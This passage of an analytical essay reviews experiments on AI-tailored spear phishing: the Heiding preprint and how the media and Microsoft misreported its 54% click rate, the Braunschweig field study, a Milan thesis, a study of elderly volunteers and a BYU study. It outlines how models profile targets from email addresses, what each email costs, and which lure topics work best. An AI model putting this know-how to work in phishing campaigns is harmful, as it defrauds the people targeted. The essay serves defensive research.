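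heise online's *Researchers*, an article on a German technology site, did give the number of participants. But it equated the AI emails with "human-personalized phishing", although the experts had sent one email to everybody. It also turned the preprint's easily misread 350% into a "3.5-fold" increase.

Other outlets made a worse mistake by confusing the control email with the experts' email. Malwarebytes' newsletter, as quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Study Shows AI Can Enable Information-Stealing (Phishing) Campaigns* (2025), compared 54% for AI with 12% for "traditional, human-crafted" emails. *AI phishing scams are now more effective than manmade ones* (2025) made the same comparison in its headline. But people also wrote the experts' email, which did as well as AI. A Reuters article republished by Carrier Management (2025) got this comparison right and mentioned that the recipients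 were university students, but it wrongly said that ChatGPT, rather than Claude, wrote the emails.

Heiding and colleagues also posted a summary online. One commenter was glad to have evidence for a risk that people had long talked about, but was puzzled not to have heard of scammers fully exploiting the method. The authors replied that it was just a matter of time, and that they hoped defenders would use the head start. Their reply doesn't explain the delay, but the study suggests one reason: a scammer with one good email may gain little from researching each target. Outsiders would also have trouble recognizing such attacks.

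Other commenters disagreed about whether AI companies should be liable for this kind of misuse. One author pointed out that sophisticated phishing and marketing may differ only in intent, so blocking phishing could hinder marketing.

### Microsoft's use of the figures

Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report*, published in October (Microsoft, 2025), repeated the study's click-through rates of 54% for AI-automated phishing and 12% for "standard attempts", along with a possible fiftyfold increase in profit. A reference at the back credits the preprint to "Harvard Kennedy School et al.", but the text omits the sample size and the fact that the recipients were volunteers. Because the figures follow a statement about how phishing had changed over the past year, readers could easily mistake them for measurements of real attacks.

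Other Microsoft publications omitted the credit. The infographic *AI’s double-edged influence* (2025) shows the same two rates without a source, and its endnote attributes all data to Microsoft's own incident response team unless otherwise stated. In the blog post *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026), Microsoft wrote that "we are seeing click-through rates reach 54%" when attackers use AI, compared with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. This presents the 54% as an observation of real attacks, but the post's only reference is to the *Digital Defense Report*, which took both numbers from the preprint, where 54% was the click rate among 26 volunteers.

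The same post is more useful on the commenter's question. Microsoft wrote that attackers were using AI to research targets and write better lures, but that a human was typically still involved and AI was not running whole campaigns by itself.

News sites then credited the figures to Microsoft. PC Gamer's *People are falling for AI phishing attempts 4.5x more often* presented them as a finding about people in general, and SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* listed them among the results of Microsoft's report. When the 54% appears in several places, it probably comes from the same 26 people each time.

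### A test on 7,741 university employees

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran a much larger experiment and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026 as *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany as part of its regular security training. Earlier experiments had tested AI-written emails on 9,000 to 37,000 people, but had not tailored the emails to individuals. Czybik and colleagues do not cite the 2024 study, so their experiment is an independent test rather than an attempt at replication.

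The team started with only email addresses, and a web search found public information about the owners of 4,010 of them. Openly available language models, running on the team's own hardware, picked out the relevant parts of the first five search results, compiled a profile and wrote an email. This took about 45 seconds and cost about three cents per person, close to the four cents in the 2024 study.

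The AI-tailored emails went to 3,310 people. Another 100, chosen at random from those with public information, each got an email that a senior researcher wrote by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing. Everyone else got one of two generic emails, either a fake password reset adapted from earlier training or an AI-written survey invitation.

Among people whose email was delivered, 10.4% of the AI-tailored group clicked (330 of 3,177), compared with 3.9% of the generic groups (144 of 3,653) and 24.2% of the handwritten group (24 of 99). The paper reports 10.0% for the AI-tailored group because it divides that group's clicks by emails sent, but divides the other groups' clicks by emails delivered.

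### Why 10% and 54% are hard to compare

A week before the first phishing email, the Braunschweig staff received a message that announced the exercise, linked to training material and told them to delete anything suspicious. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier field experiment in which people clicked more when nobody had warned them. The volunteers in the 2024 study were also expecting emails, but they thought these would be marketing.

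The staff had not volunteered either, and some probably never saw the email, because the team had collected their addresses from web pages or guessed them from common names. About one email in ten did not arrive, and some of the others may have reached unused accounts. Participants in the 2024 study had recently signed up with their own addresses.

The AI also had a harder job in Braunschweig. It started without the sign-up details that the 2024 tool had. The team used models small enough to run on a single graphics card, partly because of the university's privacy rules and partly because they assumed an attacker who avoids commercial services. In a small side trial with consenting people, ChatGPT produced better profiles than the local models.

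One difference that could have raised the Braunschweig rate is that the university's spam filter was set to let the emails through. This probably had little effect, because the filter flagged only one of the 3,949 emails the team tested against it.

The 10% result shows that 54% is a bad guess for a large organization that trains and warns its staff. The experiments differed too much for it to show that 54% was wrong for the people in the 2024 study. It is more informative to compare how much better the AI emails did than the generic ones within each experiment.

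### How much did tailoring add?

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI spear phishing "almost triples" the click rate of generic phishing, by a factor of 2.74. That figure appears to be based partly on the handwritten emails, since the factor for the AI emails alone is 2.6.

Both numbers are too high as estimates of the effect of tailoring, because the tailored and generic emails went to different kinds of people. Only people with public information could get a tailored email, while about 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without any. Those people clicked on generic emails less often than people with public information did, possibly because more of their accounts were inactive. The team also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people with public information, which allows a fairer comparison. The table combines the two generic emails and counts only delivered messages.

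| Recipients | Clicked AI-tailored email | Clicked generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Short public profile | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium public profile | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Long public profile | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| All with a public profile | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) |
| No public information | not sent | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) |

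Among people with a public profile, the tailored emails got about 1.8 times as many clicks as the generic ones (95% interval roughly 1.2 to 2.5). Chance would produce a gap this wide in about 1 in 1,000 experiments. The advantage is less certain against the AI-written generic email alone, which 6.8% of these people clicked (18 of 264), because chance would produce a gap that wide in about 1 in 15 experiments.

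As in the 2024 experiment, the tailored and generic emails also differed in subject, which weakens the comparison. The tailored emails were mostly conference invitations, seminar announcements and requests to collaborate, while the generic ones were about a password and a survey. In two exercises at the same university in 2024, generic password emails got click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%. A better generic email might have closed more of the gap.

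The wide interval around the 2024 study's multiple of 4.5 includes this result, so the two experiments are consistent. The Braunschweig figure is much more precise, though, so the true advantage may be toward the lower end of that interval.

### People with the most public information

People with long profiles clicked on tailored emails about half as often as people with shorter profiles, and hardly more often than they clicked on generic ones. Heiding and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

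Czybik and colleagues think long profiles lowered the click rate because the models paraphrased them more and lost concrete details, whereas models given short profiles tended to repeat the few facts they had. Their measurements support this only weakly. The emails reused a median of 17% of the profile's words in the long-profile group and 18% in the other two groups, which seems too small a difference to halve the click rate.

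The recipients may have differed too. A professor with a long web page probably gets many unsolicited conference invitations and may have learned to ignore them. People with long profiles clicked on generic emails about as often as everyone else, so they were not obviously more careful in general. However, that comparison rests on ten clicks per group.

Whatever the reason, the people with the least public information to remove were among those who clicked most, which weakens the case for removing such information as a defense.

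### AI against individually written emails

The handwritten emails are the best test so far of whether AI writes spear phishing as well as an expert. AI did worse in Braunschweig, where the expert's click rate was more than twice as high. Only 99 of the expert's emails were delivered, so the expert's true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above 10%.

This is a fairer human baseline than the single shared email from 2024. The Braunschweig researcher wrote a separate email to each person and had the same information and the same set of invented senders as the models. The team chose the 100 recipients at random, so these recipients should also resemble the people who got the AI emails.

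The researcher needed only seven minutes per person, while the 2024 study's profit estimates assume half an hour, so they probably overstate the cost of human spear phishing.

A single phishing specialist wrote all the handwritten emails, and another expert might have done worse. The models were also weaker than the ones in the 2024 study, and much weaker than the best models today. Czybik and colleagues treat the handwritten rate as an upper bound for more advanced models, but there is no reason why a better model could not beat a person who has seven minutes to write an email. The experiment shows that small local models lost to one expert, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have lost too.

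AI is still far better at producing large numbers of emails. At the Braunschweig rates, the researcher would need about 48 hours of work to get 100 clicks. The models would need fewer than 1,000 emails, at a total cost of about $29.

### Smaller tests

*Artificial Scams*, Maroni's master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, also measured clicks. A system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each student a tailored message, starting from the student's email address. Eight of 28 recipients (29%) clicked, compared with one of 27 (4%) who received a generic email.

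Maroni did not assign people to the two groups at random. The tailored emails went to students from cybersecurity and machine learning courses who had filled in a form to take part, while the generic ones went to engineering students from a university mailing list about three weeks later. Some of the difference in clicks may come from differences between the recipients. The generic group also had only one click, which is too few to give a reliable multiple.

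Identifying someone from an email address can be hard. In the thesis's preliminary tests on people with personal websites, the system chose the correct name only 51% of the time. The 2024 agent, which had the sign-up details, found the right person far more often. Two of the three people who replied to Maroni's tailored emails pointed out a mistake, one a wrong name and the other a wrong interest.

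*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, a later study by Heiding and Lermen, tested AI-written emails on 108 older volunteers from two seniors' groups in California. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked at least once. The click rate per email was 4.5% (12 of 268).

These emails came from nine shared templates, so the experiment did not test individual tailoring. The results cannot show whether AI did better or worse than a human scammer, because nobody received an email written by a person. They also do not show that older people are less vulnerable than students, since the two groups received different emails. Heiding and Lermen describe the 12 as "compromised", but as in the 2024 study, those people had only opened a link.

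A Brigham Young University study asked people whether they would click on phishing messages instead of recording whether they did. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024) first described it as a pilot in a preprint, *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, and it drew wider attention after journal publication in 2026. According to Paubox's *study finds some staff cannot spot ai written phishing messages* (2026), each of 25 volunteers sorted 12 printed text messages by how likely they would be to click, and marked the point above which they thought they would. GPT-4 wrote half of the messages using the volunteer's survey answers, and students in a course on deception wrote the others.

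The volunteers placed 28% of the AI messages above their threshold, compared with 21% of the students' messages. The interval for this difference of 6.7 percentage points runs from 2.9 points in the students' favor to 16.3 in AI's favor, so the study does not show that either side was better. When the volunteers guessed which messages came from AI, they were right 52% of the time, about the same as chance.

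News reports presented these opinions as behavior. According to KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds*, AI messages "fooled people" about 28% of the time, and AI matched or beat humans at "generating a click" in 80% of cases, although there were no links to click. The Daily Herald's *Raising the alarm* (2026) repeated the claim about fooling people, but also reported Francia's explanation that recipients had ranked the messages by how convincing they were. The coverage is recent, but the work began around 2023 with GPT-4, so it is weak evidence about current models.

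In the Utah study, the topic of a message made a clearer difference than who wrote it. The volunteers put 38% of job-related messages above their threshold, compared with 19% of those about hobbies and 17% of those that drew on social media posts. Paubox reports that this was the only comparison that remained significant after statistical adjustment. It fits the evidence from the click experiments that the choice of offer matters a great deal, and it suggests that an attacker may gain more from knowing where someone works than from knowing their hobbies.
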